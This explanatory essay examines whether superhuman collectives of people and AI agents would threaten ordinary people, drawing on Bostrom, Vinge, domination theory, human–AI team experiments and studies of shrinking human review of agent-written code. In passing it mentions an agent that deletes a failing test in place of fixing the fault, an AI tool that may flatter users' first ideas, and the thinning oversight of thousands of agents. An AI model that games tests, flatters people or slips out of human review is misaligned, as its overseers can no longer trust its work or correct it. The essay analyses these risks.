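# Superhuman collectives of people and machines: whether they threaten ordinary people, and the link to concentration of power

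## What a superhuman collective is and what it would mean for it to be a threat

A superhuman collective is a group of many people and machines that work together so closely that the group far outperforms any person and any present organisation in most fields. It is one of several ways in which writers have imagined intelligence going beyond the human level. Such a group would affect a great many people who have no special say over it. The question is whether these ordinary people, some working inside the collective and others living outside it, would be safe.

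The machines that matter most here are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. A system that is told to repair a fault in a company's software and then spends hours reading files and running tests is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims of those it is meant to serve. An agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the fault repaired may be very capable, but it is poorly aligned. This definition does not specify whom the system is meant to serve, so a collective's machines could be perfectly aligned with its owners and still disregard everyone else's interests.

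### How high the bar is

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It does best on problems that split into parts, so that members can work on them in parallel and check the results separately.

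Bostrom used "current" in that definition to mean the early twenty-first century, and he set the threshold high. Increasing the world's population by half would not reach it, and neither would a better way of running scientific conferences. Compared with the Pleistocene, humanity has arguably come close already, since its population has grown at least a thousandfold and it has acquired writing and printing. (Whether present firms and states qualify is a separate dispute.) To show what would count, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If a scientist of Einstein's rank appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

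In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader doubted that so many geniuses would produce proportionally more. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed the way science is organised, saying that scientists cannot absorb, or even find, most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. The count was not online to check, so the figure deserves little weight, but the objection shows why a superhuman collective should be defined by its performance rather than its headcount.

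Bostrom wrote that a group is limited by its members' abilities, the effort of passing information between them, and organisational distortions such as status games and hiding bad news. AI agents could ease some of these limits, because an organisation can run as many copies of a capable agent as its computers allow, and the copies can exchange files quickly. It is much less clear that AI agents would make an organisation's members more honest with one another.

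He thought better networks and organisations might in the long run yield weak forms of superintelligence, but would more likely help people build other forms. He was more sceptical about wiring brains to computers. A faster connection would not remove a person's bottleneck, which is how fast the brain makes sense of information. Each brain also stores concepts in its own way, so a link between brains could not simply transfer thoughts. "Close" integration therefore need not mean implants, and sharing work through screens, speech and common files may be the closest useful form of integration between people and machines.

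The more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, compares artificial superintelligence with large groups of human experts rather than with a single person. For example, a group might consist of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and books of 2010. By this standard, a system is superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms such groups on virtually all tasks that people care about, in a tenth of the time or less.

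Limiting the experts to technology available in 2010 keeps the threshold fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so if the experts could use any tool, the threshold would rise over time. At the extreme, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

Genewein and colleagues wrote their standard for AI systems, but it also applies to mixed groups of people and agents. A mixed group that meets it is a superhuman collective. They also considered a stricter test, "human obsolescence", which a system passes if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role, when people would still be needed to direct the system to results they find worthwhile. The test is still useful for a mixed group, because if the machines do equally well without the people,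 the collective has no practical reason to keep them other than their own wishes or legal rights.

A collective could meet any of these definitions and still have poor judgement on some matters. Bostrom wrote that an organisation might run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet get a few of the largest questions wrong and bring on its own collapse. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would remain subject to physical and mathematical limits. Outsiders could still defeat a superhuman collective in some areas.

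### Why Vinge doubted that people make it safer

The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, was an early writer to consider whether a superhuman group that includes people would be safer than a superhuman machine, and he was not convinced that it would. In the paper, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or biologists might improve the human brain. The other two routes combine people and machines. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, or the link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.

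Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He suggested projects such as entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and building local networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He wanted designers to regard such a group's activity as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order.

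He had hoped that this approach would be clearly safer, but he wrote that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. He added that a being designed from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

These two worries call for different answers. An elite would form if some people got the enhancement and others did not, so wider access would reduce that problem. Wider access would not remove competitive instincts, since everyone who joined would bring them along. Vinge's remark about an elite concerns enhanced individuals, so applying it to a collective assumes that members would have the same kind of advantage over outsiders that enhanced people have over unenhanced people. That seems plausible if the collective admits few people, and much less plausible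 if it admits nearly everyone.

Vinge offered no evidence for either worry beyond a general picture of human evolution, which he himself qualified. He wrote that much of the deadliness may be unnecessary today, in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and are absorbed into the winners' enterprises. He concluded only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

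Others are more hopeful. In VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence*, an AI researcher argues that linking people into a collective is safer than trying to build human values into a machine, because nobody can predict whether those values will hold in the long run. The researcher has worked on this approach for a decade and is promoting it, so the argument should be read with some caution. Vinge also expects human motives to carry over into the collective, but the two disagree about whether that is good.

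### Harm, domination and marginalisation

"Threat" can mean direct harm, domination or marginalisation. A collective does direct harm when it kills or injures people or takes what belongs to them, on purpose or by mistake. People are dominated when a power can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not it does so. They are marginalised when they lose influence and income because others no longer need their work, consent or support. Vinge touched on all three. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome. He also repeated a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens. In the best outcome he could imagine, he hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment", which others would be free to withhold.

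One example shows how the three differ. Suppose a collective supplies a region with its electricity, medicine, credit and police. Its doctors and agents cure more patients than any hospital before them, prices are low, and nobody is harmed. But the collective answers to no court or electorate, and there is no other supplier. A resident who quarrels with it may suffer no harm because the people and systems in charge let the matter pass, but she is still dominated, since they could cut off her power or call in her loan tomorrow.

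Domination and marginalisation can occur separately. If the collective can interfere with the residents at will but depends on their labour, they are dominated but not marginalised, much like a slave whose master needs the work. If agents have taken over all the paid work and the residents live on an allowance that the courts protect, the residents are marginalised because nobody needs them. But they are not dominated as long as the courts can overrule the collective and stop anyone from interfering with them at will. Even a collective that does neither, because it is under strict public control and employs half the region, could still poison a river by accident.

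Of the three ideas, domination needs the most explaining, because it counts as a threat even if it never causes visible injury. The modern account comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who traces it to the Roman republic. In an interview with Persuasion, he said that the Romans took freedom to mean having no master, and illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Such a slave may do whatever he likes all day, but he is still unfree because he can do so only because his master allows it.

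Theorists disagree about who or what can dominate, and about whether having a certain kind of power is enough or whether someone must use or abuse it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The definition above follows Pettit, who holds that having the power is enough. There is more agreement that domination comes in degrees and does not require total power over anyone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The region's residents could keep a great deal of freedom in private life and still be dominated in matters of medicine and credit.

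How to end arbitrary power depends on what makes it arbitrary. For Pettit, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people under it. Christian List and Frank Lovett, who work in the same tradition, hold that power is arbitrary when no impartial rules constrain it from outside. In the example, an independent court with published rules would satisfy List and Lovett. Pettit would also ask whether the residents could make the collective take their interests into account. Either remedy requires a court or a public that can tell what the collective is doing and enforce a ruling against it. They may not be able to do so if the collective outperforms every other organisation at law, persuasion and investigation.

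The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's idea to superintelligent machines. He started from Marvin Minsky's quip that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argued that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that an AI with the power to interfere in people's choices without reference to their interests would dominate them however well it treated them. The argument depends on the power rather than on what holds it, so it also applies to a collective. The important exception is people with a real share in running the collective, since pets have no share in their owners' decisions.

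There are two serious objections. The first is that the definition is too broad. Any large enough crowd of neighbours could band together and coerce anybody, so if the mere ability to coerce counts, nobody has ever been free. The obvious reply is that a crowd must first organise itself, and may fail to, whereas a standing collective can act at once. But this makes the difference one of degree, and defenders of Pettit's view have to say where to draw the line. The second objection is that even if people would lose freedom, the loss may not be bad overall if they gain enough in health and wealth. Someone who finds the region in the example attractive is weighing freedom differently from Pettit and Sparrow, not making a mistake.

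### Who threatens whom

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for many without effective checks. Concentration of power often goes together with domination, but the two are not the same. A collective of a hundred million people who all vote on its policy could dominate the billions outside it without concentrating power in this sense, because its voters are not few. A small board with wide powers is not a concentration of power either if courts and elections can reliably stop it.

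The example of the voters relies on a distinction between members and outsiders. Members take part in the collective's work or depend on it for daily decisions, while outsiders are affected by the collective but take no part in its work. A collective might enrich its members at outsiders' expense, or it might leave outsiders alone while constantly watching and steering its members. Ordinary people can be members without having a say in what the collective does, as when a warehouse worker takes each instruction from an AI agent.

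It matters whether a threat comes from the collective as a whole or from the people who direct it. Philosophers call an organisation a group agent if it forms its own judgements and pursues its own goals, which may differ from those of its members. A superhuman collective might be a group agent that acts in ways its directors did not intend and cannot easily change. It might equally do exactly what a few directors want, in which case the danger lies in what they want and how they came to control it.

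The remedies for these two dangers conflict. If the collective is drifting toward an outcome nobody chose, the natural response is to give its directors more control, through better-aligned machines and tighter supervision of the people. But these measures also make the collective more obedient to its directors, which increases the threat if the directors are the danger.

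## What people and machines can do together that neither can do alone

A hospital treats more patients than any single doctor could because its staff work in parallel, and it treats harder cases because they specialise. AI agents extend both advantages, since an organisation can run many copies and each can draw on a large part of the published literature. But a firm could get both from AI agents alone, so these advantages are a reason to include people only while people do some part of the work better than the machines.

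Another reason to include people is that they make different mistakes from machines, so consulting them can help even if they are worse on average.

### How different mistakes cancel

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a piece of arithmetic, the diversity prediction theorem, that makes this exact. Suppose several people estimate a number and the group adopts the average of their estimates. Then:

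squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

For example, if the true value is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean estimate is 105, and the three estimates differ from it by 25, 5 and 20, so their variance is (625 + 25 + 400) / 3 = 350. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the squared error of the mean estimate. This works for any set of numbers, because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the error of that average, and the differences from an average sum to zero.

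The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Variance is never negative, so the group's squared error can't exceed the members' average, but it can easily exceed that of the best member. For example, if a machine estimates 102 and a person estimates 120, their average is 111, which is much less accurate than the machine's estimate alone when the true value is close to 102.

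The group could also give the two estimates unequal weights. Suppose the machine is typically off by 2 and the person by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best mixture gives the person's estimate about 1% of the weight and lowers the typical error from 2 to 1.99. With ideal weights, including the person's estimate does no harm, but the benefit soon becomes too small to justify paying a salary.

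Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may give nearly the same wrong answer, and averaging their answers then barely improves accuracy. Adding a few people could help more than adding another thousand copies. But a few differently built models from other companies could too, so a group that needs members who make different mistakes may not need people.

### When the pair beats the better partner

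In real teams, a machine often makes a suggestion and a person decides whether to accept it; the two rarely average their answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), a medium to large gain, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

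The average combines two opposite effects. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI system alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the system. When the system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the system achieved alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up on different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time both at sorting pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, which was less than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

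If the two partners' mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and about 88% of the hotel reviews. So both pairs had plenty of chances to correct each other's mistakes. The pair sorting birds achieved most of the possible gain. The pair reading reviews did slightly worse than its better partner would have done alone, because they could not tell which of their two answers was right.

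Combining people and machines lowered performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and seemed to raise it on creative tasks such as writing or making images. The creative gain was based on only 34 measurements and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large for that. Giving people the machine's explanations or its stated confidence made no detectable difference. In more than 95% of the systems the human had the final say, and only three experiments divided the job in advance so that each partner did the part it was better at. Those three suggested a gain, but it could also have been due to chance.

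The experiments behind these results predate AI agents, and most used narrow classifiers. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that a person and a machine could each attempt alone, but a superhuman collective would matter most for work that neither could do alone. A person should still improve the pair when she can tell where the machine is wrong, though spotting its errors should get harder as the machine improves.

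### How people faded from computer chess

Chess crossed that line within about two decades. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in Spain, and both players could consult a chess program, much as Vinge had proposed in 1993. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, beating a field that included grandmasters with their own machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine would beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better way of working with it. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and where to make it look deeper.

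That skill lost its value as the programs improved. The best ones are now rated several hundred points above the strongest humans. On the chess rating scale, a gap of 400 points means that the weaker side should score about one point in eleven. A human partner who overrules such a program in an ordinary game is usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs and gives them days for each move, but most of its top-level games end in draws, so players have little chance to show that they helped. It is hard to say when human partners stopped contributing anything, because organisers rarely match mixed teams against the same programs playing alone.

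Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play itself millions of times. Most of the work a collective would be paid to do is different. A new product or a research plan, for example, has no clear result to score it by when it is proposed.

### A field experiment on open-ended work

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested work of this looser kind at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 of its professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know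 how each proposal had been produced then rated them.

Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So one person with a chatbot did about as well as two people without one, and adding a second person to someone who already had the chatbot barely raised the average score. The difference between pairs with and without AI was small enough to be due to chance.

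Having both a partner and AI may have helped people produce the very best proposals. About 6% of people who worked alone without AI produced a proposal in the top tenth of all submissions, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher for pairs with AI. People who worked alone with AI showed no clear gain on this measure. The best proposals matter more than the average one to a company that will develop only a few of the ideas.

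The experiment also measured how well people came up with ideas and how well they chose among them. Each participant or pair wrote down five ideas, then picked one to develop. The AI tool improved the ideas, but pairs using it picked their own best idea only roughly 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without it. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. Dell’Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool may have flattered people about their first thoughts, or that people understood ideas less well if they had not worked them out themselves, but they did not test either explanation. The final proposals still improved because the better ideas more than made up for the worse choices.

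AI also made the proposals less varied. Individual researchers working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but when they used AI, the two groups' proposals could no longer be told apart by how technical or commercial they were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues welcome this as a way of breaking down barriers between departments, and for a single employee it probably is. But a company that pairs two professions because they see different things gets less out of the pairing if both have consulted the same model beforehand.

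The experiment had no group consisting of the AI tool alone, so the results show that AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models, and the pairs had one day to get used to each other.

### How much of the work machines already lead

AI companies are probably the nearest thing to a mixed collective in daily operation. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction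 while a person supervises.

Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. If the figures are right, the share of work that people at Anthropic supervised rather than closely directed rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months.

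Anthropic's index of AI's role in its own R&D has limits. The company measured itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company concedes there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index also measures how much work falls at each level, not how much faster the research goes.

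Outside checks have helped only a little so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

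Anthropic's figures on oversight are more informative about the human role than the 26% is. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. Software checks every action before it runs and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those cases go to a person. The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, so people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million through this channel, though they may well review the agents' work in other ways too. No staff could read everything 30,000 agents write, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its staff do.

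### What happens to human review

The best evidence on how this changes an ordinary company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covers a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before the team merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

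Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. Not all of this came from AI, and developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They found little sign that people were gaming the target, since pull requests got larger and developers had not simply worked longer hours. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

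The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have already been giving all the careful attention they could.

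The firm's records showed no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed or in the rate of follow-up repairs. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. It is weaker evidence that human review had been unnecessary, because neither measure would detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years, or a security flaw that nobody has found yet. The firm was unusually keen on AI and put no limits on its use, so other companies may be moving more slowly.

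Public software projects show a similar but noisier pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they were often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the public code of 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after accounting for who submitted them. The large drop was among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. People reviewed already only about 50% of this group's changes in early 2024, before coding agents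 were in use, and the rate later fell below 30%.

AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker to check, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

### Why people become the bottleneck

The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why adding processors to a computer soon stops making it faster: some steps can't run in parallel, and they come to take up nearly all the time. The same sum applies to a group in which machines speed up and people do not. If machines do a share p of the work and become s times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

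$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose machines take over 90% of the work and do it 100 times faster. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of machine work, so the total gain is about 9-fold. People account for 92% of the remaining time. Halving the human share to 5% raises the gain to about 17-fold. Making the machines ten times faster again would do much less:

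| Share of the work left to people | Gain if machines are 100 times faster | Gain if machines are 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

The incentive to remove people therefore grows as their share of the work shrinks. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the group's speed, while cutting it from 5% to zero multiplies the speed by six, or by about fifty with the faster machines.

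Anthropic has said that human code review became its bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main limit on progress.

The formula simplifies real organisations by assuming that every step waits for the one before. In practice, an agent can start on something else while its last piece of work waits in a queue, and a company can hire more reviewers or give them better tools. OpenAI names computing power as another limit besides people, and a drug company has to wait for results from patients. Suppose that clinical trials take up 5% of the original work and people another 5%, with machines doing the other 90% a hundred times faster.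 Giving the people's share to the machines as well raises the gain from 9-fold to only 17-fold, because the trials still take as long as before. A group therefore loses less speed by keeping its human members in fields that depend on slow experiments.

### How long a collective stays mixed

Amdahl's law accounts only for speed, but an organisation that cares about results will also consider mistakes. It has reason to keep a person involved as long as the errors the person catches would do more harm than the delay. Better machines weaken that reason, because they make fewer errors that a person can spot and spend more of their time waiting for the person. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, and expect this to increase the pressure to automate them.

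On this evidence, the mixed stage will be shortest where results are easy to check, as in chess, and where delay is harmful. Much of software development fits that description. People should remain useful for longer in choosing among options that no test can rank. The Procter & Gamble results suggest this, but one experiment with an old model is weak evidence for a general rule. People should remain useful longest in deciding what the work is for, because a machine's answer to that question is good only if people would accept it. None of this is enough to predict when the mixed stage will end. Anthropic's jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that AI research could pass through it within a few years, but this is one company's measurement of itself over a short period. The law or the owners could still keep people in a collective after their work is no longer needed.

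The risk that people will leave while they are still useful is more worrying than the speed at which they leave. Chess players stopped overruling their programs because the results showed that it no longer helped. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, careful human review shrank because there was too much to read, though nobody had established that it was useless. A collective under the same pressure could lose its human checks while they were still catching errors, and its usual measures of quality might not show the loss for years.

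A collective could also go on looking like a mix of people and machines long after the people had stopped influencing what it does. A reviewer who approves forty changes a week without comment still counts as a human in the loop. Outsiders who rely on the people in a collective to keep it safe would need to know how often those people change the outcome, which they can't learn from a count of its members.

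## Whether states and firms are already superhuman collectives

Large organisations combined people with machines long before anyone built an AI agent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever is used as part of a machine is part of it. He had armies, corporations and government bureaus in mind. He warned that leaving decisions to such an organisation carries the same risk as leaving them to a metal machine, since either gives good answers only to those who ask the right questions.

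Later writers have claimed that states and firms are already superhuman intelligences. If they are right, the record of states and firms is direct evidence of how superhuman collectives treat ordinary people. Otherwise it is only an analogy, and it could make such collectives seem more or less dangerous than they are.

### The claim that they already exist

In *Emergences*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (2019) described corporations and nation states as hybrids of people and technology that are far more powerful than individuals in some ways and much weaker in others. In an essay published the same year, he called them "hybrid superintelligences". One of his examples was lobbying, where a corporation can follow the details of bills in Congress in a way no citizen can. He thought governments were responding more and more to corporations as a result.

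Hillis also claimed that these hybrids have goals of their own. Conspiracy theorists found one another on Facebook, for example, and he attributed this to the company's business model rather than to anyone's decision to help them. He argued that no individual can control such an entity, citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. But the law rules out only complete control, which people rarely need. A driver steers a car without tracking every part of the engine, and a court can stop a company from selling a drug without understanding how the company works.

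In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman also treats states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers. He dates them from the seventeenth century and credits them with a "First Singularity", in which economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. He thinks modern states resemble machines because people can copy their design and run it almost anywhere, as the prosperity of both Denmark and South Korea suggests. He does not count ancient Rome as such a machine, although it was powerful.

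Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, sets a much lower bar. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in religions, cultures, corporations and democracies, because they can all do things that people can't do alone. By that standard, a band of hunters that kills a mammoth is superintelligent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a similar suggestion about forager communities in the discussion after Hillis's talk. Used this way, the word covers nearly every human group and no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones.

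Richard Danzig gives the most careful version of this argument in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He claims only that bureaucracies and markets process information faster and in larger quantities than any person can, and that, like machine learning, they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and then look for patterns. This makes them powerful but rigid, because information left out of the inputs has no effect on the result. Danzig thinks the most pressing concern about machine intelligence is how bureaucracies and markets will use it.

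These writers disagree about how much to fear such collectives. Gopnik pointed out that people became healthier and had fewer accidents as modern states and companies spread, so such entities will not necessarily work against individuals. Hillis replied that whether they do depends on the balance of power, which he thought technology was tipping towards corporations. He had already granted much of her point in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), writing that organisations serve people imperfectly but that we could not feed seven billion people without them.

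Hillis worries about tightly joined hybrids of people and machines. Weyl sees almost the opposite danger. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. He cited Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process were better able to improve their own step. The example suggests that integration makes a group productive and perhaps better for its members, but it has no obvious bearing on people outside the factory.

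### Which tasks groups are good at

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, rejected the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He agreed that companies are superhuman at work they can split among many people. Boeing, for example, can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But he argued that a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go in 2010 than its strongest player, who would not have beaten the world champion. A company also doesn't think faster than its employees, because a thousand people need as long as one to work through steps that each depend on the last.

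In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles says that a team of reasonably good players sharing one army in the strategy game StarCraft will lose to a single very good player. The explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity.

Yudkowsky and Miles both mention the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from around the world over the internet. Thousands of people voted on a typical move. Kasparov was apparently reading the forum where his opponents discussed their moves, so the game is weaker evidence than it looks.

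Two years earlier, however, Kasparov had lost to a computer built by IBM, whose staff couldn't have beaten him by pooling their own chess skill. Google's DeepMind did the same in Go in 2016, with a program that beat a leading player. Yudkowsky's argument is about the limits of what people can achieve by pooling their thoughts, and it is much weaker when applied to a group that can build or rent a machine for the tasks its people do badly.

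Hillis's examples, such as lobbying and feeding billions of people, consist of many small jobs that different people can do at once. Yudkowsky's are mostly contests in which one mind has to understand the whole position. Both are right about their own examples. They disagree about the work in between, such as corporate strategy or a research programme, and neither offers much evidence about it. Yudkowsky asserts that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, which is plausible but hard to measure.

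A group can produce a design that is beyond any one member, which qualifies the claim that a group can't have a thought none of its members could have. Nobody at Boeing knows the complete design of an airliner, for example, but each part of it came from someone who understood that part. Because people understand each part, there is a limit to how far a company can surprise outsiders, who may not foresee the whole plan but can usually follow each step once they look at it. They might not be able to follow the steps of a machine that reasons beyond the human level.

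Under the definition used here, a superhuman collective must far exceed every present organisation, so no present state or firm qualifies. Existing states and firms are superhuman at some kinds of work but not others. They can still be dangerous. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to an essay that used the record of companies to play down the risk from AI, points out that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. A state's power over its residents rests largely on police, taxes and armies, so it can dominate them without thinking better than they do.

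The comparison therefore can't settle how dangerous AI is. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and wanted people to focus on corporations instead. Yudkowsky objected that the harm corporations do isn't evidence that superintelligent machines would be safe. He added that people have survived corporations partly because each corporation has other organisations of similar ability around it, and partly because its directors can go to prison.

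### How a firm can decide what most of its directors reject

Ordinary voting can lead a group to a judgement that most of its members reject, so Hillis's claim that a corporation has goals of its own need not imply a mysterious group mind. Runciman notes that people who want to silence individuals have often abused the idea of a group mind.

Suppose that an insurer's three directors are considering whether to replace the claims staff with AI agents. They all agree that the company should do it if the agents are accurate enough and the law allows it, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

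| | The agents are accurate enough | The law allows it | Replace the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. Two of the three directors think the agents are accurate enough, and two think the law allows the change. Together those views imply that the board should make the change, but two directors oppose it. If the board votes on each premise and acts on the results, the staff lose their jobs although most directors think they should stay. If it votes directly on the change, the staff stay, although the board's recorded opinions on the premises imply that they should have gone.

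Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a version of it in 1986. In the usual example, a court of three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the problem its first mathematical treatment in 2002. They proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results on connected questions like these if it treats all voters alike and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

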